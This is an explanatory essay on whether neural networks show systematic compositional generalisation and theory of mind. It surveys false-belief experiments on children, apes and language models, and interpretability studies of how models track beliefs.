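Like Epstein's pigeons, the network passed because its trainers had set out to make it pass. But it worked out a language that was new to it rather than repeating trained answers. Lake and Baroni also report that it could infer some rules of kinds that had not occurred in training. The approach has worked on other tasks too. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes another network, trained on many related tasks, that could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

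But the acquired skill has limits. Lake and Baroni conclude that their network succeeds when a new language resembles the training languages as a whole, even if the instructions are new. Critics think this falls short of systematicity. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite work by Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) and by Woydt and colleagues (2025) in which the network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned. For example, it could not extend a rule to more repetitions, and its answers depended on which label went with which meaning.

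Some of these failures are stronger evidence against systematicity than others. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish systematicity from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Failures on longer sequences count mainly against productivity. But sensitivity to labels counts directly against systematicity, because a learner that has grasped a rule should apply it equally well whether the word for red is "dax" or "wif".

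MLC solved the "jump" problem after training that showed the network "jump" in many combinations, which the original test had been designed to prevent. In most training episodes, the researchers shuffled the verbs and the actions, so a command such as "walk twice" could become "jump twice", paired with an action such as LOOK LOOK. Because the meaning of "jump" kept changing, the network still had to get its real meaning from one example. This training may make the comparison with people fairer, since people have had a lifetime of evidence that new verbs work like old ones. But the result doesn't show that a network can learn the rules from the original training set alone.

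So the network seems to have acquired a real but limited capacity to use new words in familiar structures. However, the test no longer distinguishes symbol systems from neural networks trained this way. If a symbol system gets 99% of the "jump" items right and the network gets 99.8%, the likelihood ratio is about one. For a transformer with ordinary training, the ratio is still above 100. Someone who knows the score but not how the system was trained can therefore no longer infer much about its architecture.

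The results from people don't distinguish between the two architectures either. Lake and Baroni scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers of their 25 participants. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic program that knew the correct rules and made the same two kinds of error scored −357.2. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5 in favour of the program, which is negligible for this much data, and Lake and Baroni treat the two as equal.

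In a second task, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. The network predicted their guesses much better than a symbolic program did. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the program had only three biases that researchers had written into it. The result is evidence that a trained network is more flexible than a simple program, but weaker evidence about whether people think with symbols.

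### Permitting systematicity and explaining it

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that building a systematic network would not be enough. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, quotes their argument at length. They grant that a network could be wired to represent John loving Mary if and only if it can represent Mary loving John, but say the same kind of network could equally link the first ability to an unrelated one. In a symbol system, they say, anything that can think the first thought must be able to think the second. They believe thought is systematic by a law of nature, so they want a theory that explains why it must be.

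The 2023 results support part of this. The same transformer design was almost perfectly systematic on the "jump" items after one kind of training but performed very poorly on them after another, so the architecture evidently allows systematicity but does not guarantee it.

It's less clear that symbols guarantee systematicity. Paul Smolensky, whose networks Fodor and McLaughlin were criticising, replied that the classical theory assumes systematicity without explaining it. Hadley thinks this is too harsh, since classical theorists can appeal to procedures that operate on the structure of symbols. But he points out that the symbols alone are then not enough. A programmer could write a symbol system that accepts "John" only as a subject, which could represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Connectionists should be allowed to assume suitable weights if classical theorists may assume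 suitable procedures.

This reply seems right to me about the comparison between architectures, but it leaves open why a mind would have suitable procedures or weights. Lake and Baroni explain their network's weights by its training, which rewarded systematic answers over thousands of changing languages. They admit that no child learns this way, but suggest that children may still improve through practice as they keep learning new words and combining them with old ones.

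People might not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's standard. Participants in the 2023 study were wrong about a fifth of the time, even though the examples stayed on the screen and the researchers had discarded answers from people who had not mastered them. Their errors weren't just random, since the symbolic program that made human-like errors predicted their answers far better than one that made arbitrary errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably say that misapplying a new rule about coloured circles is a failure of performance, which is very different from being unable to think that Mary loves John. If so, some of the network's errors may also be failures of performance.

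Young children provide a more direct test, but the evidence conflicts. Hadley cites research suggesting that children are not strongly systematic in the earliest stages of learning a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage where they treat noun phrases differently depending on whether they are subjects or objects. If Hadley is right, the human mind also permits unsystematic understanding, at least for a while.

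A more basic problem with judging test results by this standard is that even a person who never made a mistake would show only that they are systematic, not that they had to be. To claim that people have to be systematic, we would already need a theory of their architecture, which the systematicity argument was supposed to provide. The standard is reasonable for a theory of the mind, but it gives no reason to deny a network a capacity that we grant to people on the basis of their behaviour.

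The standard may also explain why the debate has lasted so long. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported no known case of a major supporter of the classical view conceding in print that a network had met the challenge. The networks of the time may indeed have failed it, but if no behaviour could have satisfied the critics, the lack of concessions is weak evidence that they did.

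### Current language models

The "jump" experiment is hard to repeat with a large language model, because the model's training text contains nearly every common word in nearly every construction. In 2023, Lake and Baroni's preliminary trials suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, but trials that old are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Much of the clearer evidence comes from smaller transformers, whose training data researchers can control.

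Millière and Buckner survey this work. Standard transformers now do almost perfectly on artificial tests that put familiar words into familiar structures. They did very badly on tests of new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. But in 2023 Wu, Manning and Potts found that these failures came partly from accidental features of the notation the networks had to answer in. When the researchers adjusted the training data without changing its meaning, the networks improved significantly. The earlier scores had therefore understated what transformers can learn, much as the container task had understated the abilities of dogs.

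Ahuja and colleagues also found generalisation to new structures in a 2025 study. They trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent, and the models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. A model that had learned only which words tend to be neighbours should have failed.

Other researchers have looked inside the networks for the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer trained on an artificial task had developed circuits that store the value of a variable and retrieve it later, much like a computer's memory. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that in another transformer, which solved a compositional task, some components passed on the positions of words and others retrieved the arguments of functions. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that actual language models attach a kind of numerical tag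 to each entity and its attributes, which records which attributes belong to which entity. Researchers have also found evidence of symbol-like mechanisms in models that solve analogies.

Millière and Buckner think transformers can learn systematic computations, but consider it debatable whether these amount to a classical symbol system. Test scores can't settle this, because they don't show how a network gets its answers. If the mechanisms turn out to work like a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn will have been right about what systematic thought requires, even though the networks learned these mechanisms from data. So far, most of the detailed evidence comes from small transformers on artificial tasks, and it isn't known how much a large model relies on such mechanisms when it processes an ordinary sentence.

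## False-belief tests in children and language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to predict their behaviour from these. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. The best-known test of it, the false-belief task, originated in replies to their paper. Language models now pass the standard version almost every time, and researchers have spent several years altering the task to find out why.

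### Why the belief has to be false

Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach. When she then chose between photographs, she usually picked the one that showed a solution. They suggested that she understood what the person wanted. But Sarah may just have known which objects go together, such as keys and locks, or picked the action she would have taken herself.

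Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that an experiment of this kind could not settle the question. Most everyday beliefs are true. If Anna believes the apples are in the kitchen, and they are, anyone who knows where the apples are can predict where she will go without considering her beliefs. Considering her beliefs leads to a different prediction only if she is wrong. Dennett's example was young children at a Punch and Judy show, who squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff. They know that Judy has got out and that Punch thinks she is still inside.

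A false belief therefore does the same job as the questioner who didn't know the answer in Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans.

### Maxi and the chocolate

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief, in an experiment that Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) describe in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. In the story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. His mother eats a piece, puts the rest in a green cupboard and leaves. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. A later version uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, and Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. The experimenter asks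 where Sally will look for the marble, and also where it really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

The task was designed to rule out the possibility that a child passes by simply saying where the object really is. It does this very well, because a child who answers that way will point to the green cupboard and fail. The youngest children probably did so, since about half of them would have passed if they had been guessing. The task is much less effective at ruling out guessing. If a child who understands false beliefs passes 86% of the time and a guesser passes 50% of the time, one pass gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 in favour of understanding over guessing.

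Failure is also hard to interpret. Some psychologists believe that infants under two can pass once the task no longer depends on complex language. If they are right, the 3-year-olds who failed understood false beliefs but could not show it on the test. Others think that only a verbal test can show real understanding of false beliefs.

### Rules about behaviour

A child could also pass by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule doesn't involve beliefs, and the false-belief task doesn't exclude it.

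The psychologist Daniel Povinelli made a general version of this objection to experiments on chimpanzees, and philosophers now call it the logical problem. A chimpanzee can't observe what another chimpanzee knows, so it has to infer this from something it can observe, such as whether the other was facing the food when someone hid it. It then uses the inference to predict what the other will do. A second chimpanzee could make the same prediction directly from the observable fact, without any thought of knowledge. This is possible for any cue the first chimpanzee uses, so the behaviour is equally likely under both explanations, and the likelihood ratio between them is one.

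To address this problem, Povinelli proposed a test in which an animal tries on two visors that look equally opaque from the outside, although it can see through one of them. The animal then watches someone else wearing one. It has never seen how others behave in these visors, so it has no rule to apply, but it could use its own experience of not being able to see. In 2019, Kano and colleagues ran a similar test on great apes, using a barrier that some of the apes had found to be see-through at close range and others had found to be opaque. Only the apes that knew it as opaque looked towards the place where a person behind it would wrongly search. A sceptic can still say that the apes had learned a rule about acting from behind barriers and extended it to others, but this is less plausible than the original rule because it needs an extra step that nobody proposed before the result.

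The logical problem is worse for language models. Their training text includes a huge number of descriptions of what people do after they see or miss something, so they could have learned far more rules than a chimpanzee or a child. It is also hard to devise an equivalent of the visors for a model that has never looked through anything.

### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations (2023–2024)

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the two kinds of story he used. In "unexpected transfer", someone moves an object while the main character is away, as in the story about Maxi. In "unexpected contents", the character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model has to complete a sentence about what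 the character believes.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied in the same month with altered versions of these stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. In others, a friend told the character the truth, or the question was about the person who had moved the object. Each alteration changed the correct answer, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the answer that fitted the original story.

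Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, had much stricter controls. Its 40 tasks had eight stories each. One story involved a false belief. In three closely matched controls, the character's belief was true, for example because somebody had told her what was in the bag. The other four stories were copies with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight stories right. A model that always answered according to the label would fail the controls, and one biased toward the word "chocolate" would fail the swapped copies. Someone guessing between two answers would solve one task in 256.

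GPT-3.5 solved 20% of these tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. The scoring is strict because a model had to get all eight versions of a story right to solve a task. If errors were independent, a model that got 82% of the individual stories right would solve about 20% of the tasks, and it would need to get about 96% right to solve 75%. Kosinski compared GPT-4 with 6-year-olds in earlier studies, but the comparison is loose because those children didn't have to get eight versions of each story right.

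According to Hu and colleagues, Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people. They reject a similar choice about the mirror test. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's success wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. A false-belief task could likewise be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a language model.

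### The comparison with 1,907 people (2024)

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. The main part of the study compared 250 of these people with 15 separate sessions for each model on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about lies and misunderstandings. The researchers also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones but different content, in case the models had memorised the originals.

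People and models both answered the false-belief questions almost perfectly, including those in the new items. This is good evidence against contamination by memorised text. But the new items had the same plot as the old ones, so the result is no evidence against the models having learned a script in which an object is moved while its owner is absent and the answer is the old place.

A reviewer of the paper made this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* and tested GPT-4 with their own story. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse, leaves the purse with Beth and goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. After Anna comes back, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. The story has all the parts of the usual script, but Anna was there when Beth moved the tickets.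 The reviewer suspected that psychologists who had read too many such stories might make the same mistake if they skimmed this one.

Ullman had said that such changes to the test shouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but nobody had checked this. In response, Strachan and colleagues gave 15 items based on Ullman's alterations to the models and to another 757 people, about 50 per item. GPT-4 did poorly again, but people also failed on half the items. People had trouble when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, and did better when the character's belief was settled before then.

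This weakens the inference from GPT-4's failures, particularly on the items that people also failed. Some of the human errors may be due to carelessness. Natalie Shapira, who had published her own critique of such tests, told IEEE Spectrum that paid online participants don't always do their best. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why people did worse on one kind of alteration than on the other.

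The faux pas results show that a single score can mislead. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Llama 2 did better than people, getting every question right in all but one session, while GPT-4 did worse than people. But the correct answer was always no. When the researchers rewrote the stories so that the remark implied the speaker did know, Llama 2 answered much as it did when the remark implied nothing either way, so it seems to have been biased towards attributing ignorance.

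The original score overstated Llama 2's ability but understated GPT-4's. Nearly all of GPT-4's errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, and its answers changed in the right direction when the researchers rewrote the remarks.

### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the story or on the wording of the question. They gave 17 open-weight models 192 versions of 12 stories in which an object is moved. The main character had a false belief about the object's location in half of the versions, having missed the move, and a true belief in the rest, having watched it. The final sentence began either "X thinks the book is in the …" or "X goes to get the book from the …", and the researchers checked which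 place the model considered more probable. They also balanced the order in which the stories mentioned the places, and confirmed that the stories were absent from the OLMo models' public training data.

Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. At the end of its initial training, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 got 94% of false-belief items right when the question used "thinks", but only 19% of true-belief items, in which the character had watched the object being moved. These scores are closer to those of a program that always names the object's original location (100% and 0%) than to those of a subject that tracks beliefs perfectly (100% on both).

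With "goes to get", the same model got 54% of the false-belief items and 90% of the true-belief items right, so it wasn't always naming the old place. The likely reason is that people tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" when he is right. A model could learn that "thinks" signals a mistake. Adding or removing a pattern of internal activity associated with "thinks" also changed another OLMo model's answers, which suggests that the word itself was part of the cause.

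This shows that a high score on false beliefs alone is poor evidence that a model understands belief, because a strong association with one word, such as "thinks", can produce it. The models may still have some grasp of belief, since adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, and "thinks" affects their answers in a similar way, although much less.

Different alterations exclude different rivals:

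| Change to the moved-object story | Correct answer | Rival that should now fail |
|---|---|---|
| New people, objects and places | Old place | Recalling the published text |
| The two places exchange roles | The other place | Preferring one word or place |
| The owner watches the move | New place | Always naming the old place |
| Someone tells the owner about the move | New place | Treating anyone who was away as ignorant |
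| The question is about the person who moved the object | New place | Ignoring whose belief is in question |
| The containers are see-through and the owner has returned | New place | Ignoring what the owner can now see |
| "Goes to get" replaces "thinks" | Unchanged | Treating "thinks" as a sign of error |

No single row excludes a model that has learned several of these rules at once, but such a model would need rules about who was present, who heard what and who can see what to pass them all.

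### What researchers are trying to measure

Reviewers of Strachan and colleagues' paper drew opposite conclusions from the same data. One thought that it conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind in GPT-4, while another recommended rejecting it. Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement in this field arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it gets those answers by the same computation.

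Hu and colleagues point out that most positive findings about theory of mind concern matching answers, while most negative ones come from altered items intended to reveal a different computation. Both sets of findings could be correct, just as a model could give the right totals without adding column by column.

A more demanding claim is that the computation works like a theory. On this view, someone with a theory of mind has a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses it both to predict what people will do and to infer from their actions what they believed or wanted. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible features of behaviour directly to mental states. A language model that lacked a theory in this sense might therefore still be like us.

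Hu and colleagues raise a further problem with altered items. An item about transparent boxes tests reasoning about transparent boxes as well as theory of mind, and the more elaborate the alteration, the less the item's score measures theory of mind in particular.

### GPT-4o and a coherent model of minds

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that psychologists designed tests for children to control for simple visible cues, not to check whether an ability extends beyond a huge body of training text. They tested the more demanding claim by asking whether GPT-4o's answers fitted together as a single theory would require, instead of comparing GPT-4o with people.

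The researchers first tested GPT-4o on a simple scenario. Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket, and each container holds apples, oranges or both. They told GPT-4o what Jason believed was in each container, what was really there and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They did this for all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a program that took account of beliefs, desires and the effort of walking than with programs that ignored some of these. A program that always answered "box" would have been correct in 85% of cases, but GPT-4o's answers matched the full program more closely.

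The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. Jason can go to a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each film is action, romance or both. Every fruit situation has a film counterpart. If GPT-4o used one general model of minds, its predictions for the two settings should closely match. The correlation was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When GPT-4o had to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his choice, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

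These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Waiting another 85 minutes is arguably much worse than walking 50 steps, so a person with a good theory of mind might also predict different choices in the two worlds. The researchers didn't give these comparisons to people, so we don't know how closely human answers would match.

Their last study avoids this problem because it compares answers within the same world. GPT-4o first inferred from Jason's action what he believed or wanted. The researchers then gave it that belief or desire and asked it to predict his action. Even a mistaken theory should lead back to the action it started from, but GPT-4o's answers often didn't. This is good evidence against a single model of minds that works in both directions, and it fits the explanation that GPT-4o had picked up many separate habits for different kinds of question. But the study tested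 only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly but did not test them.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Many newer tests check whether a model can use a belief it has correctly identified. In one of the very short stories in SimpleToM, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. She can't see that the crisps are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether what she did was reasonable.

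In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. There were two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model must usually have predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, even though it rarely made this error when asked what she knew. The youngest children make the same error about Maxi's chocolate, and the false-belief task should expose it.

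A reminder about the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%. So at least part of the failure was in performance, since the model could often use the belief when reminded of it.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a game in which the model has to act on beliefs itself. The model is a player in a room where people move objects between containers and come and go. At the end of a turn, it is told that one player will have to name the contents of a container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. The model can tell someone what is in a container or ask someone, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing anything. It should tell a teammate who has a false belief, but not one who is already right, and it shouldn't give an opponent the truth. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, and ten people to check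 that the game was playable.

The results depended heavily on whether the models could write out their reasoning before acting. Without this, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task, while the most recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reached human level at tracking what other players knew or believed. When they could reason in writing, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

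In one of Ackerman's tasks, the teammate has either seen everything or missed a change, so the rule "tell a teammate who left the room" would probably succeed. In another, the teammate may have left and still be right, for example because someone moved the object away and then back. The rule fails on this task, and the model has to track what the teammate believes. A group of the more capable models, answering without written reasoning, averaged 89% on the first task and 64% on the second, where chance is 50%. Part of their success therefore probably came from a crude tendency to tell the teammate.

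Six models of the same kind were right 99.7% of the time when they only had to report what the teammate wrongly believed was in the container. They also acted well when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew what, which raised the average on the harder task from 64% to 97%. So they could work out the beliefs and they understood the game, but they had trouble working out the beliefs and acting on them in one step.

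It would be harsh to conclude that models that failed without written reasoning lacked the capacity, since the human players were free to think before they acted. The newest models pass if written reasoning counts as part of how a model thinks, but the evidence is more mixed on whether the network tracks beliefs without it.

One weakness was in recognising when the model's own knowledge might be out of date. If the player had left the room while others stayed behind, the contents of the container might have changed, so the player should have asked a teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance, and newer models showed no sign of improvement. Even when Ackerman asked the models directly, the six were right only 61.5% of the time. Human players found this task no harder than the others, although children seem to develop a similar ability only after the age of five.

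### Games against an adaptive opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used multi-round games in which it helps to predict an opponent. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

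These games share little wording with any false-belief story, so they rule out most of the rival explanations in the table. But they raise the logical problem again, because the opponent was a computer program without beliefs, and a player could win by learning patterns in its moves.

Some results suggest that models can play better without predicting better. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's next choice before each round, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. GPT-4.1 is more likely to have really predicted the employer's choices, since its predictions were better than chance and its payoff rose to the human level.

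### Models trained on the benchmarks

Models can also do better on these tests after training on them, just as pigeons passed the mirror test after training. Saxena and colleagues trained models on up to four related questions with the correct answers, adjusting a small part of their weights in a few steps, and then tested them on another question. They undid the training before moving to the next set. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark that includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, this raised Llama 3.1's score from 41% to 54% and that of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B from 33% to 47%. A third model, Qwen 2.5, didn't improve. Training on the stories without the answers didn't help.

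Such brief training is very unlikely to have taught a model to reason about nested beliefs from scratch. The training may have taught the model what the answers tend to look like, or helped it use an ability it already had. Saxena and colleagues say the improvement alone doesn't show that the model had the knowledge before training.

When researchers showed Llama 3.1 an answered example from SimpleToM, without changing its weights, its accuracy at predicting a character's behaviour rose from 29% to 66%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26% to 14%. Both tasks depend on what the character knows, so a model that had started to use this information properly should have improved on both. At least some of the gain therefore probably came from copying a pattern of answers.

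In a 2025 study, Lu and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on theory-of-mind benchmarks by rewarding correct answers. The largest learned to write sensible reasoning about who believed what. Those with 3 billion parameters or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became short and mostly empty. Training on questions and answers without example reasoning often worked just as well.

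A high score on these benchmarks doesn't require explicit reasoning about beliefs. The small models may still have tracked beliefs, because a network can compute something without writing it down, and their accuracy carried over to other benchmarks. But many of these benchmarks have similar stories and questions, so that transfer is a fairly weak test of whether the models learned anything general.

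Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has had such training. Hu and colleagues warn that developers may keep updating a closed model with new test items, making it seem more sophisticated without changing its underlying computation. Ullman's alterations have been public since 2023, so a new model that passes them may have learned either to track what people can see or from Ullman's examples.

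### The case for counting the passes

Defenders of the models can point out that we credit people with a theory of mind on similar or weaker evidence. Povinelli's logical problem applies to adults as much as to chimpanzees, yet we don't require adults to pass the visor test. In a study by Street and colleagues, GPT-4 matched adults even on stories about what one person thinks another thinks a third person wants, and outperformed them at six levels of nesting.

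They can also argue that the rival explanation has changed so much that it no longer competes with belief attribution. In 2023 it was a simple script about absent people looking in old places. To explain the newest models' success in Ackerman's game, it must include rules for keeping a separate record of what each player has seen, updating that record when something changes and using it to choose an action. If "attributing a belief" means doing this, a system that follows those rules attributes beliefs. Someone who still denies it needs to say what a belief-attributor would do differently.

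Ackerman found some evidence that language models keep records of others' beliefs. Without written reasoning, the models that could track others' beliefs made more errors when those beliefs changed more often, but extra irrelevant events had only small and inconsistent effects. A model that just matched the story to familiar ones should have had trouble with the irrelevant events too. However, more changes of belief would also make the problem harder for a system with a long list of rules, so this result is mainly evidence against simple story matching.

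This case is strongest if "theory of mind" means reliable behaviour towards others and models are allowed to reason in writing. It is weaker if the term means a group of related abilities. People who pass false-belief tasks also tend to notice lies and avoid faux pas, but the models that nearly always recognised a teammate's ignorance often missed their own. There is also evidence that GPT-4o, which would have passed the standard task, lacked one coherent model of minds. Muchovej and colleagues' consistency test would be more informative on the models that now succeed in Ackerman's game, because a model could win the game using a set of separate rules and still make inferences and predictions that contradict each other.

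## Belief tracking inside a language model

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while answering a question and change those numbers partway through, which is impossible with a child or a chimpanzee. Researchers can use this to find out whether a model that passes a false-belief test tracks who believes what or gets the answer by other means.

A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the first layers, the activations for the name "Bob" represent little more than the word itself. Components called attention heads then copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in later layers a token's activations can also carry information about the story so far. The activations for the last token determine the model's answer.

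### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. In one of the stories used in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the activations at the end. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

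In Mistral-7B, a small model, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on some heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also predict a character's beliefs from some heads of a model that processes video.

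A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also changed the activations, pushing them in the direction that their probes associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect.

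A push that only made the model favour the original milk would also raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. A better measure is how often the model got both versions of a story right, which rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. In that model, the push may have done little more than change which answer the model favoured.

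### Activation patching and the restaurant story

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. Because they choose exactly what to copy, they can test a detailed hypothesis about what each part of the network does.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on very short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers told the model that characters form a belief only by doing something or seeing it done, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. So Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, but if the model is asked what he believes is in the cup, the right answer is "unknown".

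The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got 95% of these questions right, and 92% when the story also specified who could see whom. Most smaller models did much worse. For each experiment, the researchers used 80 cases that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain why it sometimes fails.

In a simple example of patching, the model reads a story about David and Carla, is asked about Bob, and answers "unknown". When the researchers copied in the activations for "Bob" from a run where he was in the story, the answer changed to "beer". This shows that information about the character affects the answer, but it does not show what form that information takes.

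### Lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues think the model uses a process they call a lookback, which works something like a cloakroom ticket. An attendant makes two copies of a number, puts one on the coat and gives the other to its owner. Later, the attendant matches the numbers and fetches the coat.

The network's "numbers" are marks for order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are second. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers' hypothesis has the following information in Llama 3's 80 layers:

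| Place in the text | Information there | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla" and "cup" in the story | "Second character" and "second object" | 20–34 |
| "coffee" | Copies of both marks, together with "second drink" | 33–38 |
| End of the prompt | "Second drink" | 34–52 |
| End of the prompt | The word "coffee" | After 56 |

The network does two lookbacks. In the first, the question supplies the marks for Carla and the cup, which match the copies stored at "coffee", and the network retrieves the mark "second drink". In the second, it uses this mark to retrieve the word "coffee". The network processes "coffee" before the question, so it stores marks that let it find the drink later, whichever question follows.

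### Testing the hypothesis

One experiment used a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer was "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the model's run on this story into its run on the original story, where the correct answer was "coffee".

When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, which makes sense if those activations already contain the answer. When they did it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story. The hypothesis had predicted this, because the activations copied at those layers should carry the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

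If the activations had carried the answer itself, the patch should have produced "tea", and if they had carried nothing relevant, the model should still have answered "coffee". It is hard to think of a shallow strategy that would make "beer" likely, so this result tests the hypothesis more severely than any number of correct answers to ordinary questions.

A second experiment changed the marks on the drinks. The researchers gave the model the same story with its two sentences swapped, so that "beer" came second. They then copied the activations for each drink from this run into the original run, at the same word. The words stayed the same and only the marks should have changed, but the model answered "beer" instead of "coffee". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

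In the third experiment, the researchers changed the marks on the characters and objects. When they let the rest of the network respond normally, the answer mostly stayed the same, just as the owner still gets the right coat if the attendant renumbers both the coat and the ticket. When they kept the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one copy of the marks changed, the model gave the other drink. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

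If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer that he believes the cup contains coffee. A third lookback seems to connect this sentence to the question. Copying activations from a story where Bob could see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". In layers 24 to 31, this failed when the researchers patched only the sentence about seeing or only the question and answer tokens, but worked when they patched both, as expected if two copies of a mark have to match. What information this lookback retrieves is less clear, but Prakash and colleagues suspect it is the mark of the character being observed.

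### What the mechanism rules out

In these experiments, the models' answers depended on a record of which character had done what to which object. This is good evidence that the models were not just naming the last drink, choosing the drink that usually goes with a bottle or recalling a published story. Behavioural tests can make such shortcuts unlikely one at a time, but patching can show directly what the model used instead.

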